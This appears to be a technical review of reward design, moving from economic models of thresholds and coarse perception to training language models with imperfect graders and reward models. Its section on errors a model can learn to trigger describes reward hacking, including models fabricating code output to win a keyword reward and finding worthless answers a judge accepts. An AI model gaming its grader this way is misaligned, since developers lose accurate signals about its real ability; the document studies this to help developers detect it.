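Reducing noise strengthens the agent's incentive when the threshold is at the agent's expected output, but it can weaken the incentive when the threshold is far from that output. The following table gives the marginal incentive, which is how fast the chance of the reward rises with expected output.

| Standard deviation of luck | Threshold at expected output | Threshold two units above |
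|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

If the threshold is two units above an agent's expected output and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent will rarely reach it, and a slightly better choice hardly changes that. If the standard deviation is 2, the agent often finishes near the threshold, so a better choice makes more difference. The incentive is strongest when the standard deviation equals the distance to the threshold. The incentives are the same if the threshold is two units below expected output. With a standard deviation of 1, the agent then succeeds almost regardless of what it does, so a better choice again makes little difference.

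A designer who improves a measure should therefore check the threshold too. With a threshold two units too high, cutting the standard deviation from 2 to 1 reduces the incentive from 0.12 to 0.05. If the designer also moves the threshold to the right place, the incentive rises to 0.40.

*Does improved information improve incentives?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) finds a similar effect in executive pay. The manager gets nothing if output is below a certain level, called the strike price, and a pound for each unit above it, much like the holder of a share option. Extra effort raises the manager's pay only if output ends up above the strike price, so the incentive depends on how likely this is. If the strike price is two units above expected output, cutting the standard deviation from 2 to 1 reduces that probability from 16% to 2%. If it is two units below, the same change raises the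 probability from 84% to 98%. More precise measurement thus strengthens the incentive from an option with a low strike price, unlike the incentive from a step that is too low.

If effort becomes costly quickly, the employer may do best to keep the strike price high and accept little effort. Even then, more precise measurement cannot leave the employer worse off if it is free and the employer can redesign the contract, since the employer could always add the noise back. But Chaigneau and colleagues show that the weaker incentive offsets some of the benefit, so better measurement may not be worth its cost.

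When only the agent knows the current conditions, the reward can rise in a straight line instead of following the staircase described earlier. Suppose the best action yields 1 in an ordinary year, −1 in a bad year and 3 in a good year. Luck has a standard deviation of 1 and e is 0.01. With a step at 1, the agent accepts efficiencies down to 0.975 in ordinary years, but down to 0.84 in good years and 0.77 in bad ones, because it knows the threshold is too easy in good years and too hard in bad ones. With a line rising from 0 at an output of −2 to 1 at an output of 4, the limits are about 0.94 in ordinary years and 0.93 in the others. The line is therefore a little less precise than the step in ordinary years, but much more precise in good and bad ones.

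### Other models of coarse perception

Rayo and Becker's reward is a single step partly because their agent always has the best action among its options, so the only mistakes that matter are confusing that action with others nearly as good. Other economists have studied agents that choose between two options drawn at random from a wide range. Both options may be poor, and the agent still has to pick the better one, so the reward has to separate options over the whole range.

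Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, introduced an agent that can tell only which of a few bands an option falls into. If two options fall into the same band, it picks one at random. To minimise the number of mistakes, the designer should put the boundaries between bands at equally spaced percentiles. A single boundary should go at the median, and the agent then makes a mistake a quarter of the time. Nine boundaries should go at the deciles, which reduces mistakes to 5%. Because the reward rises by one level at each boundary, it is steepest where options are most common.

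A mistake between two nearly equal options does less harm than one between very different options. *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (Netzer, 2009) therefore considers how much harm mistakes do as well as how often they occur. If options are eight times as common in one region as in another, the rule that minimises the number of mistakes places boundaries eight times as densely there. Netzer's rule places them only four times as densely, because it makes the density of boundaries proportional to the density of options raised to the power 2/3. This leaves fewer wide bands in sparse regions, where mistakes are rare but do more harm.

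*Perception, utility, and evolution* (Tudón, 2019) models an agent that perceives each option's reward with a random error. The agent seldom confuses a terrible option with an excellent one, since their rewards are far apart, so widening that gap would prevent few mistakes. The best reward function can therefore be flat across the worst options, flat across the best ones, and jump in between. The flat regions grow as perception gets worse. Tudón's equations imply that when the errors are very large, the two flat regions meet at the value of the average option, so the reward becomes a single step.

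| Model | What the agent cannot perceive | What the designer optimises | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayo and Becker | Differences in expected reward of e or less | The worst action the agent will accept | One step, at the best action's expected output when e is tiny |
| Robson | Differences within a band | The number of mistakes | Steps at equally spaced percentiles |
| Netzer | Differences within a band | The average value of the chosen option | Steps spread more evenly than percentiles |
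| Tudón | Small differences, because of random error | The average value of the chosen option | Flat ends, with possible jumps |

A designer choosing among these shapes should consider which comparisons the agent has to make. A reward that only separates the best action from the rest is little help to an agent that usually has to choose between two mediocre ones.

These models give the best reward for given conditions but not a way for an agent to adjust it when conditions change. Robson and colleagues provide a simple rule. Whenever an outcome falls into a band, the boundaries on either side move a small fixed distance towards each other. A single boundary moves up after an outcome above it and down after an outcome below it, so it stops drifting at the median, where half of the outcomes fall on each side. Several boundaries drift towards equally spaced percentiles. The rule requires knowing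 only which band each outcome fell into, not the distribution of outcomes.

A designer could use the same rule to find Rayo and Becker's threshold. If an agent always chooses the best action and its luck is symmetrical, its median output equals its expected output, so the designer could raise the threshold slightly after each success and lower it by the same amount after each failure, without knowing in advance what the agent can achieve. A far-sighted agent could still exploit the rule by holding back.

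Larger moves let the threshold adapt faster but make it less accurate afterwards. Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 1 and conditions suddenly improve by 2. If the threshold moves by 0.1 each time, it closes three quarters of the gap in about 21 periods, but then varies around the right level with a standard deviation of about 0.25. If it moves by 0.01, that standard deviation falls to 0.08, but closing the same share of the gap takes over 200 periods. Robson and colleagues suggest that people should adapt quickly where conditions change often, as in a card game, and slowly where they rarely change, as after moving to a new town.

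In one simulation, researchers gave an agent nine boundaries and then changed the distribution so that most outcomes were near the top of the range. An outcome of 0.5 had been average, but once the boundaries had adjusted, it fell into the lowest band. Average reward jumped at first and then returned to its old level. Psychologists call this return the hedonic treadmill. When the researchers changed the rule to account for the cost of mistakes, average reward generally did not return exactly to its old level.

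A threshold that moves by a simple rule also lags behind a steady trend. Suppose a single threshold moves up or down by a fixed distance each period, and outcomes rise by a fifth of that distance each period. The threshold settles at the 40th percentile of current outcomes, so the agent beats it 60% of the time. If outcomes fall at the same rate, the agent beats it only 40% of the time. An agent that cares about its average reward can therefore prefer rising outcomes to falling ones, even when the falling ones are better. A designer who forecast the trend correctly would avoid this, but would need to know more than the simple rule requires.

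### Inferring what the agent cannot perceive

All these models assume that an agent learns nothing from being unable to rank two options. *Why known unknowns may be better than knowns* (Stennek, 2022) challenges this assumption in Rayo and Becker's model.

For example, suppose trees A, B and C have expected rewards of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.37, and the agent misses differences of 0.1 or less. It can see that A is better than C, but it sees no difference between A and B or between B and C. It can still infer the full ranking. If B were at least as good as A, the agent would be able to tell B from C, just as it can tell A from C. It cannot, so A must be better than B. By similar reasoning, B must be better than C.

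With enough options to compare, this method can identify the best action almost exactly. In the earlier example, the agent accepted any efficiency above 0.30 under the straight-line reward from −3 to 4. Under that reward, the best action's expected reward is 0.14 higher than the worst action's, so the agent can tell those two apart. For any action slightly worse than the best, there is some poor action that the agent can distinguish from the best one but not from the slightly worse one. Comparing both with that poor action shows which is better.

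The single step would still work for such an agent, but it would lose its advantage over gentler rewards. The reward would no longer need to be steepest near the best action, as long as expected reward rose with efficiency and the best and worst actions differed by more than e. Stennek concludes that evolution would select a different happiness function. In the 2024 revision, Stennek adds that a "Reasoning Man" with perfect powers of inference would have muted feelings and blurred perception, because less precise perception makes these inferences more powerful. He would still choose the best action.

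This is a good objection to treating the step as the best reward for every agent with coarse perception. But the inference depends on a sharp limit that is the same for every pair of options. If the agent's chance of noticing a difference rises gradually with the size of the difference, as in the experiment on judging weights, the agent might tell A from C one time and not the next. It would then have to repeat each comparison many times to infer anything reliable. It would also have to spend time comparing good options with poor ones it would never choose. The step is still plausibly the best reward for an agent that picks among the options that seem best and does not reason about its own indecision.

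### Evidence from people and animals

There is good evidence that the value of a reward depends on what came before. Leo Crespi reported in 1942 that rats run faster towards larger rewards, and that rats accustomed to small rewards ran faster towards a large one than rats that had always had large ones. Robson and colleagues also cite a 2017 experiment in which people bid more for an item if the items they had recently seen were worth less. In a 2015 experiment, people preferred options whose value had been rising over better options whose value had been falling, as we would expect if their standards lag behind a trend.

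Brain recordings also fit the idea of a moving threshold. Dopamine neurons become active when a reward is larger than the animal expected, and in Rayo and Becker's model the reward likewise depends on the difference between output and expected output. But neuroscientists disagree about whether dopamine mainly serves learning or reflects wanting something, and Robson and Robalino note that pleasure seems to depend more on opioid receptors. The recordings are therefore better evidence about learning and choice than about happiness.

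Wages that rise with time in a job are weaker evidence of a preference for growth, because firms may also raise pay to keep workers they have trained. Robson and Robalino cite a study of airline pilots and intercity bus drivers that makes training a less convincing explanation for those two jobs. Pay in both rises with tenure, even though airlines hire pilots who have mostly trained in the military and bus drivers have little room to improve.

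In surveys, richer people within a country tend to report being happier, but there is less evidence that people become happier as the whole country gets richer, a pattern known as the Easterlin paradox. Suppose that a pound more for one's peers raises one's threshold by 0.9 at once, and a pound more for oneself eventually raises it by 0.5. If everyone's income rose by a pound for good, the threshold would rise by 1.4, more than income did, and everyone would end up less happy. Rayo and Becker point out that their formula avoids this result because peers' past income lowers the threshold. In this example, that effect would have to be at least 0.4. The formula can therefore allow for both strong comparisons with peers and strong habituation to one's own income, but economists still dispute the paradox itself.

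These findings don't show which shape of reward is right, because every model here predicts that standards will move with experience. The models also often make the same prediction about where the reward should be steepest. If an agent always chooses the best action, its outcomes cluster around that action's expected output, so the most common outcome is also the threshold Rayo and Becker would choose. A better test would offer an animal many mediocre options and a few excellent ones. The animal's reward should be steepest near the best option available if Rayo and Becker are right, but among the mediocre options if Robson is right, because those are the most common.

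## Training language models with graders that make mistakes

When developers train a language model to solve problems, the reward often comes from an automatic grader. The grader may be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, a set of tests run on the model's code, or another language model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although every kind of grader accepts some wrong answers or rejects some right ones.

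In a common version, called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and the grader scores each as 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The group's average works like the peers' average in the previous section, since it rises as the model improves.

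### The effect of random errors

Suppose the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability p (a false positive) and rejects a right answer with probability q (a false negative). The errors are random, so they do not depend on anything else about the answer. If G is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

E[score | G] = p + (1 − p − q) × G

A wrong answer scores p on average and a right one scores 1 − q. Subtracting the group's average removes the p at the front, because it raises every expected score equally. This leaves the true signal multiplied by

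J = 1 − p − q

Statisticians know J as Youden's index. In training it acts like the strength of the reward, s, in the earlier sections.

For example, let p be 0.1 and q be 0.3, so J is 0.6. Right answers score 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1. If half the answers are right, the average is 0.4, so a right answer gets +0.3 and a wrong one −0.3 before the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. With a perfect grader, they would get +0.5 and −0.5. When J is 0, right and wrong answers score the same on average, and the model has nothing to learn from. When J is negative, wrong answers score higher, so training makes the model worse.

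J can be very different from the grader's accuracy. If a model gets one question in ten right, a grader that rejects every answer is correct 90% of the time, but its J is zero.

### Where the simple rule breaks down

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the result, because random errors also affect how much the scores vary. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average gap between the scores of right and wrong answers becomes J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy scores. In the example, σ is 0.49, close to the 0.5 of a perfect grader, so the gap is still about 0.6 of what a perfect grader would give. If the model improves until 90% of its answers are right, σ falls to 0.3 with a perfect grader and the gap rises to 3.3. With the noisy grader, σ is 0.48 and the gap is 1.25, only 38% as large. The same grader therefore slows learning more towards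 the end of training.

The rule is also complicated by clipping, which developers usually use to limit how far one batch of answers can move the model. Once the probability of a word has moved by a set amount in the rewarded direction, such as 28% up or 20% down, moving it further brings no extra benefit. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that simple scaling can hold only inside these limits. They also point out that the standard optimiser rescales each update by the size of recent ones, so a signal 0.6 times as strong need not produce steps 0.6 times as large.

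Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, random errors change how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy. At J = 0.5, training should take about twice as many steps as it would without errors. Their conclusion assumes no penalty for moving away from the original model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) that with such a penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy however long training lasts.

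A calculation without the division by σ shows why. If the penalty has strength β, training settles where

odds of a right answer = original odds × e^(J/β)

Suppose the original model is right 20% of the time, so its odds of being right are 0.25, and β is also 0.25. Training with a perfect grader raises its accuracy to 93%, but training with a grader whose J is 0.6 raises it only to 73%, because the grader's errors weaken the reward while the penalty stays the same. Cutting β to 0.15 would bring the accuracy back up to 93%.

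A developer who knows the error rates p and q can instead correct the signal. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in maths and 1.5 in code.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the rule by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly changed the results of real tests and did five training runs for each combination of error rates. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

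| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

Models trained with higher-J graders did better, and learning stopped when J was about zero, as predicted. Every run ended after 1,410 updates with the perfect grader's model still ahead, so the results don't show that noisy training eventually catches up. The collapse at J = −0.1 was surprisingly severe. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, it may have written answers that exceeded the length limit. The software scored these as zero, which would have lowered J further.

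At the same J, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory of the last stage of training, but under that theory false negatives should slow learning more when nearly all answers are right. What happens at the start of training explains the result better. When most answers are wrong, a grader that accepts 70% of them gives widely varying scores, so σ is large and dividing by it weakens the signal. A grader that makes only false negatives gives nearly every answer a zero, so σ is small. If all the problems were equally hard, then with the groups of eight used here, the signal at the start would be about 25% stronger with false negatives than with false positives. The measured difference is only 1.4 points, on one model at one value of J, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

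Much noisier rewards have worked in maths. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the larger Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and reversed the scores of all the model's answers to a random share of them. With 40% of questions reversed, J is 0.2, yet accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all scores were correct. Training failed when 50% of questions were reversed, which makes J zero.

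But this model may not have needed much information from the grader. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", regardless of whether its answers were right. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, before the answers became so long that the model ran out of room to finish them. They infer that the model had already learnt to reason and that training mostly brought this ability out.

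*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that Shao and colleagues gave a related Qwen model random rewards, and its accuracy on the same 500 problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why. The Qwen model may have seen the problems before, because when given the first 60% of each, it could reproduce the rest of more than half of them. Success with noisy rewards on these problems is therefore poor evidence that another model would tolerate the same noise.

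But according to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when the grades on 30% of questions were reversed, even though J was 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning. The J rule describes only the average update. A model that rarely finds a right answer has a weak average signal, which the noise in each batch may overwhelm.

### Errors in whole groups and in single answers

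Plesner and colleagues studied how much it matters which errors occur together. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers per problem and three tests per answer. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the answer contained no properly marked block of code. They reversed test results with a probability of 10%, making a new random choice each time a problem came up. The table shows the average reward at the end of training, measured on 90 other problems without reversing any results.

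| What a single error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct tests) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every test for all 16 answers | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all 16 answers | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every test for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors shared by the whole group seem to do less harm, although most of the noisy settings had only one or two training runs.

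All four kinds of error have the same effect on an answer's expected score, so the difference must come from how errors combine within a group. An error that reverses every score in the group also reverses the update for that problem. This happens a tenth of the time, so the average update points the right way with 0.8 of its normal strength. Suppose all 16 answers are right. Reversing every score leaves them equal, so the problem has no effect on the model. If errors instead affect each answer independently, there is an 81% chance that at least one right answer gets a zero. If exactly one does, dividing by the small standard deviation gives it a normalized score of −3.9 and the other 15 answers +0.26. Training then pushes the model strongly away from a right answer. These pushes cancel out on average, but they add noise, and they become more common as the model improves.

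Lv and colleagues assumed the opposite. They reversed the grades for whole questions because they expected that errors in single answers would only slow training. They also used a different algorithm, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation in this way, so each view could be right in its own setting.

Plesner and colleagues ran more tests of errors that reverse the whole group, with three to six training runs at each error rate. They averaged the results of two evaluations late in training.

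| Error rate | Average reward | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The best estimate at 20% is a very small loss, but the data are consistent with a loss of almost three points. The intervals account for differences between training runs but not for the choice of the 90 problems, so the true uncertainty is larger. The penalty for missing code was never reversed, so even at 50% the model could learn to present its answer properly. Some of the improvement at lower rates may come from this.

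They also varied the rates of false positives and false negatives separately, in 25 combinations. This sweep cannot show which kind of error is worse, because the errors again affected whole groups, and swapping the two rates then leaves the training signal almost unchanged.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In all these experiments, the researchers drew the errors at random, so the model could not seek them out. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with fixed ones. The models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers always knew the right answer. They trained two models for 500 steps with graders that each made one kind of error, then tested them on 500 new sums.

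| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy | OLMo3-7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
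| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the two models had accuracies of about 21% and 16%, so the last grader destroyed most of the ability they started with.

The two keywords had different effects because they led the model to answer in different ways. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then usually did the sum as before. Once nearly every answer contained the word and got full marks, the reward could no longer improve the model. Rewarding "python" led the model to write computer code, which it could not run, and make up the output.

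A high J at the start of training does not rule this out. Suppose that at the start 20% of answers are right, 5% are wrong but contain the keyword, and 75% are wrong without it. The grader accepts only one wrong answer in sixteen, so J is 0.94. But right answers and keyword answers both score 1, so training makes both more likely. Once the ordinary wrong answers have disappeared, every remaining wrong answer contains the keyword, so p is 1 and J is 0. If the keyword is also easier to learn than arithmetic, because it works for every question while each sum needs its own answer, wrong answers with the keyword can replace the right answers completely.

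To find out which keywords are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a grader that accepted answers containing a different three-word phrase. The result depended mainly on how common the phrase was at the start and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers, which tended to be worse than average, and accuracy fell to 2%. Answers containing "let me verify" were also worse than average, but only 5.9% of answers contained it. The phrase disappeared during training, and accuracy reached 89%. The phrase "to the result" was common in good answers, and accuracy levelled off at 68%.

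The effect also depended on how reliably the grader accepted the keyword. When it accepted "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect grader. When it accepted "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower, and Qwen began to collapse before partly recovering. A keyword that always works earns as much reward as perfect arithmetic, but one that works half the time earns less than honest attempts once the model gets more than half its sums right. Presumably the models reached that point before the keyword became common in their answers. Some randomness in a grader may protect against an otherwise fixed error, though this result comes from one simple task.

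Fixed false negatives were much less harmful, because a model can avoid them and still has to be right to earn the reward. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learnt to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo stayed closer to English but repeated words in a way that misled the language detector. However, if a grader rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't avoid the errors and learns nothing about that subject.

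When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader for every tenth step, the models that had levelled off mostly recovered. Preventing the collapse with "python" required a perfect grader every second step. The models usually kept using the keyword but learnt to combine it with correct work.

### How often real graders make mistakes

Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for graders that developers use. Programs that check maths answers seldom accept wrong ones but often reject right ones written in an unexpected form. On the same 500 maths problems, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.90. Xin tested four configurations of popular checkers on answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms, and the share they accepted ranged from 54% to 95%. Rule-based checkers do worse outside maths. Huang and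 colleagues found that they recognised only 35% to 58% of right answers in general science.

Tests of computer code tend to err in the other direction, because a few tests can miss a bug. The original tests for the set of Python problems used by Plesner and colleagues accept 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejects, though inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. A fixed error does no special harm if the model never learns to exploit it. When Zhang trained a model with the original tests, they inflated its training reward but did not affect its accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

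Language models acting as judges are often too lenient. On the 500 maths problems, the judge that Cai and colleagues tested accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its J was 0.50. El Mansouri and colleagues measured a reward model with a similar J of 0.59, but it accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. A model would learn at similar speeds from the two graders if their errors were random. But if they always made the same errors on the same answers, the judge would be much more dangerous, because a model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the judge accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of ten runs in which five collapsed after the model found worthless answers that its judge would accept.

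The answer key can also be wrong. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with mistakes the model tended to make. Replacing 10% of them lowered average accuracy on five maths tests by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. A wrong entry in an answer key gives the same misleading reward every time the question comes up, unlike the reversed questions in Plesner and colleagues' experiments.

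### Testing a grader before training

A developer should first measure p and q separately, using answers from the model they intend to train. People, or a slower and more reliable grader, must establish which answers are right. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, and error rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate of J would be 0.6, plus or minus about 0.08. If J is near zero, more training will not help.

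The next step is to find out whether the errors are systematic. Grading the same answer several times shows whether the verdict changes, but a rule-based checker will make the same mistake every time, so the developer should also look for what the wrongly accepted answers have in common. They may share a phrase, a format or a length, or they may be numbers that are all too high or all too low. For each shared feature, the developer should check how often the model produces it and whether answers with it are usually right. The result can differ between models. In another of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the grader that ruined the other models did not harm it.

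A grader that makes fewer errors on a fixed set of answers can still lead to worse training results. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted near misses both above and below the right number with one that accepted them on only one side. The second made strictly fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, perhaps because it trained the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

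A fixed set can also miss rare errors. Suppose one wrong answer in a thousand contains a feature that always fools the grader. A check of 200 wrong answers has only an 18% chance of including one of these. Egashira and colleagues' models each produced 128,000 answers during training, so there would be plenty of chances for answers with this feature to be rewarded and become more common.

It therefore helps to search for errors deliberately. Rajan used a program to search for flaws in a well-known set of software-repair tasks. It got an incorrect repair past the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks at the first attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. Developers can fix the errors they find, but others will probably remain. Li and colleagues retrained a judge on its known weaknesses and prevented the collapses they had seen before, but a new search found more inputs that fooled the judge.

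A fixed grader can become less accurate as the model improves, because a stronger model makes more convincing mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues studied judges without an answer key, the share of wrong answers that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger. The judges were also much more likely to reject right answers to hard questions than right answers to easy ones. These measurements compare different models, not stages of one training run, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning.

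The safest check is to keep grading a sample of the model's latest answers with a more reliable grader than the one used for training. Plesner and colleagues did this when they replaced their tests with a judge, a small language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The judge's scores kept rising during training, but the model's score on the real tests for the validation problems peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652. Training with a larger judge led to a final score of 0.869. Both judges recognised over 90% of right answers, so checking only for false negatives would have given little reason to prefer the larger one.

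## Giving a language model rewards that differ enough to learn from

A grader can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor basis for training, because a model learns from differences between the scores of its own answers. If those answers all score between 0.500 and 0.502, the model has very little to learn from.

This is a particular concern with reward models, whose scores can take any value. Developers use them for tasks with no answer key, such as giving advice. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then train the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

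### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguish two properties of a reward model. Its accuracy is the share of pairs of answers that it puts in the right order. Its reward variance is how much its scores vary between the answers that a particular language model gives to one prompt:

reward variance = ½ × E[(V(y) − V(y′))²]

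Here y and y′ are two answers that the language model writes independently to the same prompt. For example, suppose a model gives a poor, a fair and a good answer equally often:

| Reward model | Poor | Fair | Good | Accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 100% | 0.0000007 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 67% | 0.2 |

A is more accurate, but the language model will stop giving poor answers much sooner if it trains on B.

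The main theorem gives the minimum time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount:

time ≥ C / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

C depends on the size of the improvement, the strength of the penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how sensitive the network is to changes in its parameters. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. This applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's scores. High variance does not guarantee fast training, because the theorem only sets a minimum time.

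The reason is easiest to see in a model that chooses between two answers. Let p be its probability of giving the better answer and Δ the difference between the two scores. Language models convert internal numbers into probabilities, and a small increase in the number behind the better answer raises the expected reward at the rate

p(1 − p) × Δ

The reward variance is p(1 − p) × Δ², which is small if the scores are close together or if the model nearly always gives the same answer. The objective is then flat, so a small change to the model hardly changes its expected reward. The rate at which the slope changes is proportional to Δ, so training cannot quickly reach a steeper region. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for language models.

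They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate reward model gives one good answer the top score and all the others low scores in the wrong order. The language model only has to learn to give that one answer, so the wrong order of the others does not matter. The proof uses a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

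The variance of the rewards matters when they are used to train the language model. If a developer instead uses the reward model to pick the best of several finished answers, only its ranking of the answers matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Testing the theorem

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several rewards. They used the scores of ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgments. They trained five other reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a standard dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept the ranking of answers to each prompt but removed nearly all the differences between their scores. They then put all the rewards on the same overall scale.

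| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The true reward rose much more slowly with the shrunken ArmoRM than with less accurate reward models. Early in training, one imperfect reward model worked better than ArmoRM itself. But as training continued, the gains from imperfect rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

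The variances may explain why ArmoRM was slow. Each reward has a total variance of 1 after rescaling, so only about a quarter of the variation in ArmoRM's scores was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, which doesn't help a model learn which answers are better. For the reward model trained only on Pythia's answers, 63% of the variation was between answers to the same prompt.

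Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch of training had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy does harm, since the six include a perfectly accurate reward that the researchers deliberately weakened. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers rise together, so only the weakened one separates their effects. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

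Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it would also magnify the random error in each update. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling did not change the pattern. The important factor is how much of the reward's range separates answers to the same prompt.

### Why the best reward depends on the model

Reward variance depends partly on which answers a language model tends to give. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to one excellent answer and 0 to everything else. A language model that gives this answer 20% of the time has a reward variance of 0.16. One that gives it once in 10,000 attempts has a variance of 0.0001, so its minimum training time is about 12 times as long. If a different reward model gave 1 to an answer that the second language model often produces, the second could have the higher variance and the shorter minimum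 training time.

Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, and which one worked best depended on the language model. The reward model with the lowest score on a standard accuracy benchmark had the highest variance for every language model. Its scores rose the most in training, but the true reward did not rise to match. A developer should therefore measure a reward model's accuracy and variance on answers from the language model they intend to train.

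### When every answer gets the same score

When all the answers in a group get the same score, the GRPO update is zero. If a model writes eight answers to a question and all eight are wrong, the group's average is 0, so each score minus the average is 0. If all eight are right, each score minus the average is 1 − 1 = 0, so the update is also zero.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update for any number of right answers. If k of the eight are right, it is

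√(k(8 − k))/8 × (direction of the right answers − direction of the wrong ones)

An answer's direction is the change to the model that would make that answer more likely. The first factor is 0.5 if four of the eight answers are right, 0.33 if one or seven are, and 0 if none or all are.

If the model solves a problem with probability p, all eight answers get the same score with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% if the model solves the problem half the time, but 66% if it solves it one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick apply the formula to 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight answers, 44% of the problems would give no update, and even with groups of 64, 17% would give none.

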